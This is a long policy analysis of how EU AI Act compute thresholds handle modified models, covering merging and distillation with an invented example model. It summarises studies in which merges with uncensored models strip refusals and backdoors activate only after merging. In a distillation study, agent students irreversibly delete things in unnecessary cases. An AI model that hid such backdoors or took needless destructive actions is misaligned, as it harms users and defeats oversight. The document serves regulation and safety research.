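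One could argue that the one-third limit is not conclusive, because the legal test is still whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indicator of that. The European Commission explicitly allows exceptions on both sides of its threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It does not do so for modifiers, and its FAQ presents the one-third limit as the condition itself. A regulator could still argue that stripping the safeguards from a model with systemic risk changes that risk significantly, however little compute it takes. That would be the natural reading of the words, but a modifier could fairly reply that the Commission had told it changes below the limit were not a concern.

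The AI Office's draft assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The final guidelines omit this assumption. The assumption is hard to reconcile with how readily the Llama 3 models complied with dangerous requests after Dombrowski and colleagues removed their safeguards.

Another weak point is that the guidelines do not explain whether to add up successive modifications. Suppose two companies, one after the other, each train Alder on slightly less than 5 trillion tokens. Together they bring its total to about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, yet neither has used more than a third of the original compute. If the second company may measure its share against the model it received instead of the original Alder, it can add even more compute without exceeding a third.

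One company can do the same with a model that starts above 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since adding a third takes the total past 10²⁵. The original developer never had to assess systemic risk, and the modifier does not count as a provider. The draft guidelines made a modifier responsible if it knew, or should have known, that the combined compute would cross the threshold. Hacker and Holweg praised that rule for stopping companies from splitting up a training run to avoid the duties. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines does not include it.

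Few companies can afford runs of that size, so the more common problem is a chain of small modifications like the one that led to Alder-Blend. Adding up the compute across the chain would not help, because even a hundred runs like Medway's would use only 2 per cent of the limit, though the changes in behaviour could still build up.

### Measuring behaviour

A regulator could measure those changes directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose ways to do this in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though their proposals do not represent the Commission's position. Their preferred method is to test the original and the modified model on tasks of graded difficulty and estimate how capable each is in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the two models is the sum of the differences:

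d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

Here o₁ to o₄ are the original model's levels and a₁ to a₄ are the altered model's. If Alder scored 5, 4, 4 and 3 and Alder-Clinic scored 5, 4, 5 and 2, the distance would be 2. If a later modifier raised the third score by another point, the distance from Alder would become 3. The distances add up along a chain as long as no modifier reverses an earlier change, so a series of small modifications would eventually cross the regulator's limit. Distances based only on the largest single difference would not add up in this way.

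The method has a serious safety gap because it measures what a model can do, and a model that has lost its refusals can do much the same things as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave this for future work.

They also describe a measure called CAPA, which compares the two models' answers question by question:

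κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose that both models get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they agree on 90 per cent of the questions, κ is 0.71. A κ of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The full version of κ uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which makes it more sensitive.

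Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability profile because general-purpose models do so many things that comparing answers across all their uses would take an impractical number of tests. But a regulator worried about lost safeguards could compare only answers to dangerous requests, where a loss of refusals would be obvious. CAPA would need some adaptation for this, because its standard form requires multiple-choice questions.

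Testing every derivative would be expensive, so the study also considers proxies, including cost, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the number of weights changed. The same amount of compute can produce different results with different training methods, so a regulator would first have to check each proxy by experiment. To check a proxy for quantisation, for example, researchers could store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, measure how far each model's capability profile moves, and see whether the number of bits predicts the change. They could then set a limit on the number of bits that matches the chosen limit on behaviour.

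The Commission's guidelines base the one-third limit on what the Commission expects such a modification to do, and cite no experiment of this kind to support it. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a figure of their own. They consider the size of an acceptable change a policy decision that data could inform but not settle.

### Adding a check for risk

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute limit and add a simple risk assessment. They wrote about the draft, but their objection to relying on compute alone applies equally to the final version. They also reject treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until thorough tests show otherwise, because many small companies could not carry out the tests.

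Hacker and Holweg propose that a modifier should become a provider if it exceeds the compute limit or if a "consequence scan" reveals major new risks. The scan borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection. A significant change in any risk relevant to the AI Act would trigger the general duties, while the heavier duties would apply only if systemic risk changed. Hacker and Holweg can accept a limit as high as a third because the scan is meant to cover changes that use less compute.

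In several of the examples, whether a company becomes a provider depends on the data. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not make its operator a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data usually would not make a company a provider, but fine-tuning on hate speech would. In another example, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a real person of a crime. The company would count as a provider even if it had used very little compute, because a scan would have detected the personal data in the reports.

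They would not extend the model rules to every accident. If an AI maintenance assistant relies on an outdated manual and a worker gets hurt, the fault lies in the choice of documents, not in the model. Ordinary liability law already gives the company a reason to choose better documents.

This test would cover many of the deliberate changes that the Commission's limit misses. It would be less effective against accidental damage. Medway's clinical text looks harmless, as did the Alpaca training set that weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A company that scanned only its data would probably find nothing wrong. It would have to test the model to find the problem, and Hacker and Holweg want to spare small companies that burden. They propose to ease it by sharing the work between original developers and modifiers.

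The test is also less predictable, because two honest companies could easily disagree about whether a risk is major but would get roughly the same answer from a compute formula. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to do a risk assessment first, although the test would at least give the regulator clear grounds to act against them.

### Developments in 2026

The rule does not appear to have changed. The European Commission's Service Desk, which says it will update its answers regularly, repeats the one-third criterion and both fallbacks, and says that few modifications qualify. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a short report on the AI Office's questions and answers, adds that the office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

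Parliament and governments also amended the Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has applied since 27 July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no changes that concern people who modify general-purpose models. The summary dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's page gives 18 July 2025.

The start-up that put Alder-Blend into a patient app might have separate duties as the provider of a high-risk system, for example if the model served as a safety component in a medical device. The Omnibus postponed the rules for such components by a year, to 2 August 2028.

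The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

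No publicly reported case so far appears to involve a downstream modifier, so the Commission has not had to decide whether a modification that uses little compute can be significant or how to count successive modifications. It has promised to review the guidelines as it gains enforcement experience, and it can amend or withdraw them without changing the Act.

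## How merging escapes rules that count compute

The one-third rule depends on training compute, and merging involves almost no training. The hobbyist in the invented example made Alder-Blend by merging two fine-tunes of Alder. A merge like this can behave differently from both of the models it combines, but on the most obvious reading of the EU's guidelines, its maker used practically no compute.

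### The arithmetic of a merge

Most merging methods are variations on one formula:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ represents the weights of the shared base model and θᵢ represents the weights of one fine-tune. Each bracket is the change that fine-tuning made to the base weights, which researchers call a task vector. The modifier chooses the numbers λᵢ, which control how much of each change goes into the merge.

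Suppose a weight is 0.50 in Alder, 0.54 in Alder-Clinic and 0.48 in the fiction-writing fine-tune. Fine-tuning changed it by +0.04 and −0.02. If both λs are 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.51, the average of the two fine-tunes. Whenever the λs add up to 1, the formula gives a weighted average of the fine-tunes. If both are 1, the merge includes both changes in full and the weight becomes 0.52. A negative λ subtracts a change, so the same arithmetic can add safety training to a model or remove it, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

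Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, so that the blended weights don't shrink overall. For two fine-tunes of the same base model, the arc and the line can be almost identical. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, 2026) tried both methods on a small Gemma model from Google and got nearly the same results.

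Averaging works less well when fine-tunes change a weight in opposite directions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, describe two common remedies. TIES discards the smallest changes, picks the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three fine-tunes change a weight by +0.04, +0.02 and −0.03, the plain average is +0.01, but TIES gives +0.03. DARE discards a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it discards 90 per cent, it multiplies the remainder by ten. This works because fine-tuning makes many small changes, most of which a model can do without.

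Modifiers can also have a program choose the settings. It builds hundreds of merges with different λs, or with a different λ for each layer of the network, tests them all and keeps the best.

The parents of a merge usually need a common base because two networks trained separately can store the same skill in different places, so averaging them weight by weight would mix unrelated numbers. Fine-tunes of one base start from the same weights and rarely move far from them. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) merged two 671-billion-parameter models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in many proportions, and every merge worked. They suggest that the parents lie in one "shared loss valley", a region of possible weights in which performance stays good all the way from one model to the other.

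### Refusals after a merge

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that merging one misaligned model with well-behaved ones can make the result unsafe. To address this, they used synthetic safety examples to choose how much each model contributes to the merge. Later experiments suggest that which models are merged matters much more than the merging method.

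Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merges from three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They merged each model separately with a harmless maths fine-tune and with a public "uncensored" fine-tune that no longer refused requests, using four methods and five values of λ. They gave each merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was.

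| Original model | Harmful answers before merging | After merging with maths fine-tune | After merging with uncensored fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | within 51–65% | within 51–65% |

The four methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other. The apparent improvement from the maths fine-tune comes mostly from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral refused far fewer requests to begin with, and even the harmless merge weakened it further.

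Other tests of ordinary merges are fairly reassuring. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports almost no harmful answers from ten merges, each combining two harmless fine-tunes. Li and colleagues merged two post-trained models from each of three families, and the merges answered between 1.9 and 24.0 per cent of harmful requests, about as many as their parents.

Testing a model on a fixed list of requests can miss weaknesses. Ma and colleagues also used automated attacks that kept rewording requests to get past a model's refusals. These attacks succeeded about three times as often against the maths merges of Qwen as against those of Llama, although the two had looked equally safe on the fixed list. Qwen was already vulnerable before merging, so its merges probably inherited most of the weakness. Someone who merges models therefore needs to know how well the base model withstands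 attack, which a clean score on a standard test doesn't show.

A merged model can also keep refusing harmful requests after losing the ability to judge how harmful they are. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another copy to refuse harmful requests. The grading model was right 77 per cent of the time. No merging method kept accuracy above 12.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing, but the merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of the adversarial requests. The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the grading training, so it overrode it. Cutting the refusal data to the size of the grading data did not fix this. One method then reached 20 per cent accuracy, but its refusal rate fell to 29 per cent.

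The case study used one very small model with equal λs, so other settings might have worked better. But the same loss could plausibly occur in Alder-Blend. Medway could have taught Alder-Clinic to distinguish a worried patient from someone planning a poisoning, and the merge could have removed that ability without any obvious sign to the hobbyist.

### Backdoors and repairs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, like the secret phrase in Qi and colleagues' experiment. Researchers showed that backdoors could survive merging, first in image classifiers and later in language models. A single compromised parent can compromise the whole merge, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025).

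Checking the parent models doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor can stay inactive and undetected in one parent, then become active only after someone merges that parent with harmless models. The paper recommends auditing models both before and after merging.

Li and colleagues obtained a similar result without any trigger. They altered pairs of models so that each model still refused most harmful requests by itself, but the merged models answered 71.9 to 85.4 per cent of harmful requests. They overstate the safety of the altered models by describing them as about as safe as the originals. One altered Llama 3 model gave harmful answers 23.3 per cent of the time, up from 1.0 per cent. Comparing it with the original would have revealed the problem, but a buyer who tested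 only the altered version might have accepted it.

Merging can also repair safeguards. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) blends a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning (one task vector and a λ below 1 in the formula). This reduced the damage to safety and improved performance on the new task. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges a fine-tuned model with a safe one only in the layers that fine-tuning has degraded. It did better than other defences on four language models. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports large safety gains for medical and financial models, with little or no loss of specialist skill.

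For Medway, this would be a cheap way to recover some of the refusals that its clinical fine-tuning had weakened. But Ma and colleagues note that the methods' inventors tested them on fixed lists of requests, so the methods may work less well against a persistent attacker.

Ma and colleagues also propose a check that a modifier could run before merging. The modifier compares a public model that has lost its refusals with the original to find where in the weights the refusals were removed, then measures how much a new task vector overlaps with that change. In their tests, the check distinguished uncensored fine-tunes made in the same way as the public model from fine-tunes that added a real skill, without needing test data. It does not detect accidental damage from a harmless fine-tune or a base model that was fragile from the start.

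### The size of the gap

Merging two fine-tunes by the formula takes six operations per weight: two subtractions, two multiplications and two additions. For models with 70 billion parameters, that comes to

6 × (70 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

Training Alder on a single token takes as much compute as the merge. The one-third limit for Alder is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the hobbyist could repeat the merge 5 trillion times before reaching it. Even the stricter limit that applies when nobody knows the original compute would allow about 79 billion merges.

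An automated search uses more compute because the modifier has to run each candidate. At two operations per weight per token, testing 1,000 candidates on a million tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is still 1/15,000 of Alder's limit, and the Commission might not count this compute, because its guidelines exclude purely diagnostic tests.

Merging has received little attention as a way around compute rules. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable without a matching rise in its counted compute: fine-tuning, reusing a model (for example by distillation), enlarging it, and spending more compute when it answers questions. Merging is not one of the four. The paper proposes that US regulators start counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original model's compute,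 but a merge would fall far below that threshold.

### Counting the parents' compute

Paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines covers merging. A developer who combines existing weights, by merging or averaging, or who starts training from them, must add the compute "used to train the combined model weights" to the new model's cumulative total. The Commission compares that total with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

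Suppose that a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and two companies each fine-tune it with another 10²³ FLOP. Both fine-tunes have a total of 9.1 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. A third company then merges them. If the shared base counts once, the merge's total is

9 × 10²⁴ + 10²³ + 10²³ = 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the base counts once for each parent, the total is

2 × (9 × 10²⁴ + 10²³) = 1.82 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

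The threshold lies between these two figures, and nothing in paragraph 121 settles which one is right.

Counting the base once seems the better reading. The Commission's general principle is to count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the base's developer performed those operations only once. Paragraph 121 also covers averaging, so under the other reading a developer that averaged ten snapshots from one training run would have to count the run ten times. Still, a cautious company might add up the totals that the parent models' developers published and get the higher figure.

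The choice matters for real models such as R1T2 Chimera, a merge of three DeepSeek models that the German firm TNG released in July 2025. All three derive from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. That base model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the standard formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting the base three times gives 9.9 × 10²⁴, and the parents' later training could push the total over the threshold. Counted the same way, Alder-Blend would exceed the threshold at 1.26 × 10²⁵, although nobody would expect a hobbyist's blend to be much more capable than Alder.

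If the base counts only once, though, paragraph 121 does little to close the gap. Because the parents usually share a base, a merge's total is normally only slightly higher than its largest parent's. For a merge of Alder fine-tunes to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the fine-tuning runs would have to use a combined 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to training on 8.8 trillion tokens. Paragraph 121 would mainly affect merges of models that other companies had already trained at great expense.

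### What counts as the modification

Crossing the threshold does not by itself make the person who merged the models a provider. That depends on the one-third test, which is based on the training compute "used for the modification". Paragraph 121 concerns the cumulative total, and the Commission does not explain whether a donor model's compute also counts towards the modification.

Suppose the hobbyist treats Alder-Clinic as the original and the fiction-writing model as the donor, and that the donor's developer also fine-tuned Alder on a billion tokens. The limit is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

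| What counts towards the modification | Compute, in FLOP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the merging arithmetic | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | No |
| The donor's fine-tuning as well | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | No |
| All the donor's training, including the shared base | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

Counting the compute used to train the shared base would make almost everyone who merges fine-tunes of one model a provider, even a company that blended its fine-tune with the original to restore refusals lost in fine-tuning. This would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that few modifications meet the test. Counting only the compute used for the donor's fine-tuning is more sensible, because that is the part the merge adds, but it would rarely change who counts as a provider.

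The argument for counting donors' compute is stronger when the original model has systemic risk, because cumulative compute then counts, and paragraph 121 applies to it. For other models, only compute that directly updates the weights counts, and a donor's fine-tuning updated a different model's weights.

Orrick advises companies to keep a running total of their modifications in case they eventually add up to a new model. That is sensible for a company that trains a model repeatedly. But merging would hardly change the total unless the company also counted the compute used to train the donor models, which it could do only if it could identify those models and find the figures.

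The one-third test is only an indicator of significant change, so one could argue that a merge that takes a model over 10²⁵ FLOP is significant by definition. A hobbyist might still fall outside the Act, which applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, though giving a model away can count as commercial activity.

### Whether merges are mostly minor

In the experiments, harmless parents with a sound base usually produced merges about as safe as themselves. This gives some support to defenders of the current rule, who could argue that most merges are too minor to justify any duties. But researchers built most of these merges themselves, so the results do not show how often people on model hubs choose an uncensored parent or a weak base.

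*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) defends the rule more strongly. It tests two post-trained models, each merged with its base model. Merging weakened protection against toxic output but barely changed scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, which stayed between 60 and 62 per cent for the Qwen model. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model.

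This argument is reasonable for attackers, who could also download an uncensored model directly. It is weaker for other users. A merge that follows instructions better than the base model and refuses less than the post-trained model could be more useful for causing harm than either. The availability of a less safe model elsewhere also doesn't help the start-up's patients, who are relying on a model that they, and probably the start-up, believe still has its safeguards.

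Merges of large models can also change capabilities enough to matter commercially. Klagges and colleagues at TNG Technology Consulting made their first Chimera by merging DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its faster general model V3-0324. It scored about as well as R1 on tests of maths and conversation while producing 40 per cent fewer tokens, making it cheaper to run. By late May 2025, a month after its release, one online service was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day with it. TNG's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes the later R1T2 model as significantly more intelligent than R1, though not quite as good as its strongest parent.

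Merging did not produce a leap in ability here, although Klagges and colleagues cite a smaller merge, of a maths model and a coding model, that beat both parents on reasoning tests. The behaviour of their own merges changed more abruptly than their ability did. When R1 contributed slightly less than half of the weights, the merges generally did not mark their reasoning off from their answers as R1 does, but at 50.4 per cent or more they usually did. If refusals can change as suddenly, testing a merge with a slightly different λ would be a poor substitute for testing the one people will use.

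A regulator that measured behaviour, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, would need to compare a merged model with each of its parents, because it might behave similarly to one and very differently from another.

Under the compute test, TNG probably has no provider's duties for its merges, and its risk documentation is thin. On risks and limitations, the model card for the first version, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025), refers users to guidelines Microsoft wrote for a different DeepSeek-based model. The card for the later version, *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, advises users in the EU to assess their own compliance with the AI Act or stop using the model after 1 August 2025. Those users did not make the merge, and most have less expertise than TNG to assess it.

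## What distillation passes from one model to another

Medway fine-tuned Alder on a billion tokens of clinical text. Suppose it got that text by asking a larger closed model medical questions and saving the answers. Alder-Clinic would still be a modified copy of Alder, but much of its medical knowledge would come from a model that Medway never had a copy of. It might also have acquired behaviors from that model that nobody could detect by reading the answers.

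### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one that needs little enough computation to serve many users. They noticed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. By learning these ratios, the new model (the student) learns how the original (the teacher) generalises.

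However, a confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues solved this with a setting called temperature. A model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each option, then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. If three options have scores of 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent at a temperature of 1, but 52, 29 and 19 per cent at a temperature of 5.

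During distillation, both models use the same high temperature, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −T² Σ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ log s

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the high temperature, and s is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The sum is smallest when the student matches the teacher. The term with λ rewards the student for assigning a high probability to the correct answer, and usually works best with a low weight. Raising the temperature weakens the sum's influence on training, and the factor T² restores it.

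On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then trained the small network this way without any images of 3s. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

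When the teacher is a language model, it supplies a probability for every token that could come next, which means tens of thousands of probabilities at every position in a text. To get them, the student's developer needs either the teacher's weights or a service that reveals the probabilities. The method is also harder to use if the two models split text into different tokens.

### Training on written answers

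A closed model usually returns only text. The student's developer collects the answers and fine-tunes the student on them, which makes each token that the teacher wrote more likely. This is the same as setting the teacher's probability in the formula to 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for every other token. The student therefore learns less from each token, but the developer can collect millions of answers and discard the wrong ones. The method requires only an ordinary customer's access, and Anthropic and US agencies have accused rival firms of using it on closed models.

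### The teacher as grader

The student can also write the answers itself and have the teacher grade them, which researchers call on-policy distillation. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used a version that compares the two models at every position in the student's text:

D = Σ p_S(v) log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for v. D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and large when the student gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

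A version that needs less compute works like reinforcement learning. The student gets a reward of log p_T − log p_S for each token it writes. If the student gave a token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher gave it 5 per cent, the reward is −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to write that token again.

Both versions need the teacher's probabilities, but a teacher can also grade whole answers in words, which works with a closed model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with its own models. The team had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It used these to train a separate reward model, which scored R1's answers during the last part of its reinforcement learning, when R1 was learning V3's preferences without copying its text.

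### What students gain

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small student models along with R1, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues made them by fine-tuning open-weight models from two other companies, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The training set had 804,745 examples, or about 4.3 billion tokens, and each student went through it two or three times. More than three quarters of the examples were problems in maths, coding, science or logic. The team sampled several answers to each of these problems and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek says creating its fine-tuning data cost about $10,000 in chip time, not counting the cost of training the teacher.

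| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B base, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
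| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Current models have long overtaken all of these. Guo and colleagues report that the students beat the ordinary chat versions of the models they came from, but the paper doesn't give scores for the original base models. The best comparison is therefore with a second copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, which Guo's team trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. This copy generated more than 5 million answers over more than 10,000 training steps, at 512 answers per step, but it still did much worse than the student trained on 800,000 of R1's answers.

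### What does not come across

The smallest student solved three times as many competition maths problems as GPT-4o, but did much worse in science and coding. Its science score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. It was built on a model specialised in maths, and 4 billion tokens of answers could not replace the broad knowledge that a large model picks up in pre-training.

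Gains may also be limited to tests that resemble the training questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on larger models' correct answers to science and reasoning questions. The students generally improved on MMLU-Pro, which had supplied some of the training questions, including in the non-scientific subjects that the training had left out. But most of their scores hardly changed on GPQA Diamond, a separate science test, and on a test of following instructions.

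*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) is more sceptical about distillation in general. In its experiments, random controls often matched or beat the accuracy gains usually credited to the teacher. Students also picked up a disproportionate share of the teacher's mistakes, and this effect grew as their training relied more heavily on the teacher. A developer can filter out wrong answers in maths, where they are easy to check, but Medway would find it much harder to do the same with clinical advice.

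### Traits that pass unnoticed

Distillation taught one student something useful, how to recognise a 3 it had never seen. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that traits unrelated to the training data can pass between models in a similar way. They gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and trained a student on the numbers, and the student came to prefer the same animal.

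The student picked up the teacher's preference when the two models shared a base, but not when they had started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues suggest that two copies of one base encode things in the same places. Training a student to write the teacher's numbers therefore moves its weights towards the teacher's in general, including the weights that hold the preference.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, and cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect. Tang and colleagues found some transfer without a shared base, though it was weaker. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences and counted a student as a success when its probability of naming the animal was higher than in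 any control.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in probability among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*All but the last row are for Pythia models.*

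They also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. In the Pythia models, then, much of the effect came from how often the teacher used each number. All these models had about a billion parameters or fewer, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

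The effect seems to be much stronger when teacher and student share a base, though a shared base doesn't seem strictly necessary. Developers of derivatives often use models with the same base anyway. For example, if Medway used Alder-Clinic to write training data for another copy of Alder, teacher and student would share a base.

### Unsafe habits in harmless data

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous habit can pass in the same way between agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. They then had this teacher write 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as listing files or writing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained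 any of 25 patterns such as "delet", "wipe" or "purg". They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining plans.

The test used 100 tasks in which deletion was possible but unnecessary, such as handling a suspicious file that the agent could archive instead. The original Llama model chose a destructive action first in 1.2 per cent of trials, and the student in 35.5 per cent. Some of this increase came from the style of the plans, which taught students to commit to one action immediately. To measure this effect, the team trained a control student in the same way, but from a teacher that had learned to archive or suspend things instead of deleting them. The control student chose a destructive action first in 6.9 per cent of trials.

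The team then let the agents investigate before acting and ran the agents' actions in a simulated environment. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of runs, compared with 6.4 per cent for the original model and 11.2 per cent for the control.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Three repeats of the main experiment gave rates of 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the rate rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent on average, but one of the three students ended up below its starting point. A teacher that deleted things only when given a trigger phrase did not pass on that behaviour, possibly because the teacher had learned it only weakly. Students almost never deleted anything when a task explicitly forbade it.

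Inspecting the data more carefully did not help. The team had another language model check 1,200 plans that had passed the filter, and that model removed one of them. Student models trained on the rest still chose destructive actions first in 41.8 per cent of trials.

Dang and colleagues could not work out how the habit passes between models. The filter may explain it, because it removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's plans and so left an unusual selection of tasks. Even if no single remaining plan showed the habit, the collection as a whole could still reveal what the teacher tended to do. But the habit also passed between larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter removed much less.

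Ordinary prose can pass an attitude from one model to a quite different one. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They had both versions answer the same ordinary science and reasoning questions and kept only the correct answers. They then tested the student models trained on those answers on management decisions with a stated risk of harm to people.

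Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm in 58.7 per cent of cases when distilled from the cautious teacher and in 31.0 per cent when distilled from the other. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model that does not share the teacher's base, the figures were 51.5 and 28.1 per cent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Mistral model as the teacher, the effect was weaker, and Granite students of the two teachers hardly differed.

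The two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2 per cent of positions, often ordinary words such as "how". Leaving those positions out of training narrowed the gap between the students by 29 per cent for Qwen and 59 per cent for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. The effect also appeared, with a smaller gap, when the students wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only graded it.

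Tang and Yen set out to create teachers with contrasting attitudes, so two ordinary commercial models might differ less in attitude. But Medway could read every line of its clinical text and still miss an attitude like this. To detect it, Medway would have to test the finished model in situations where the attitude matters. Dang and colleagues recommend such testing for both teacher and student.

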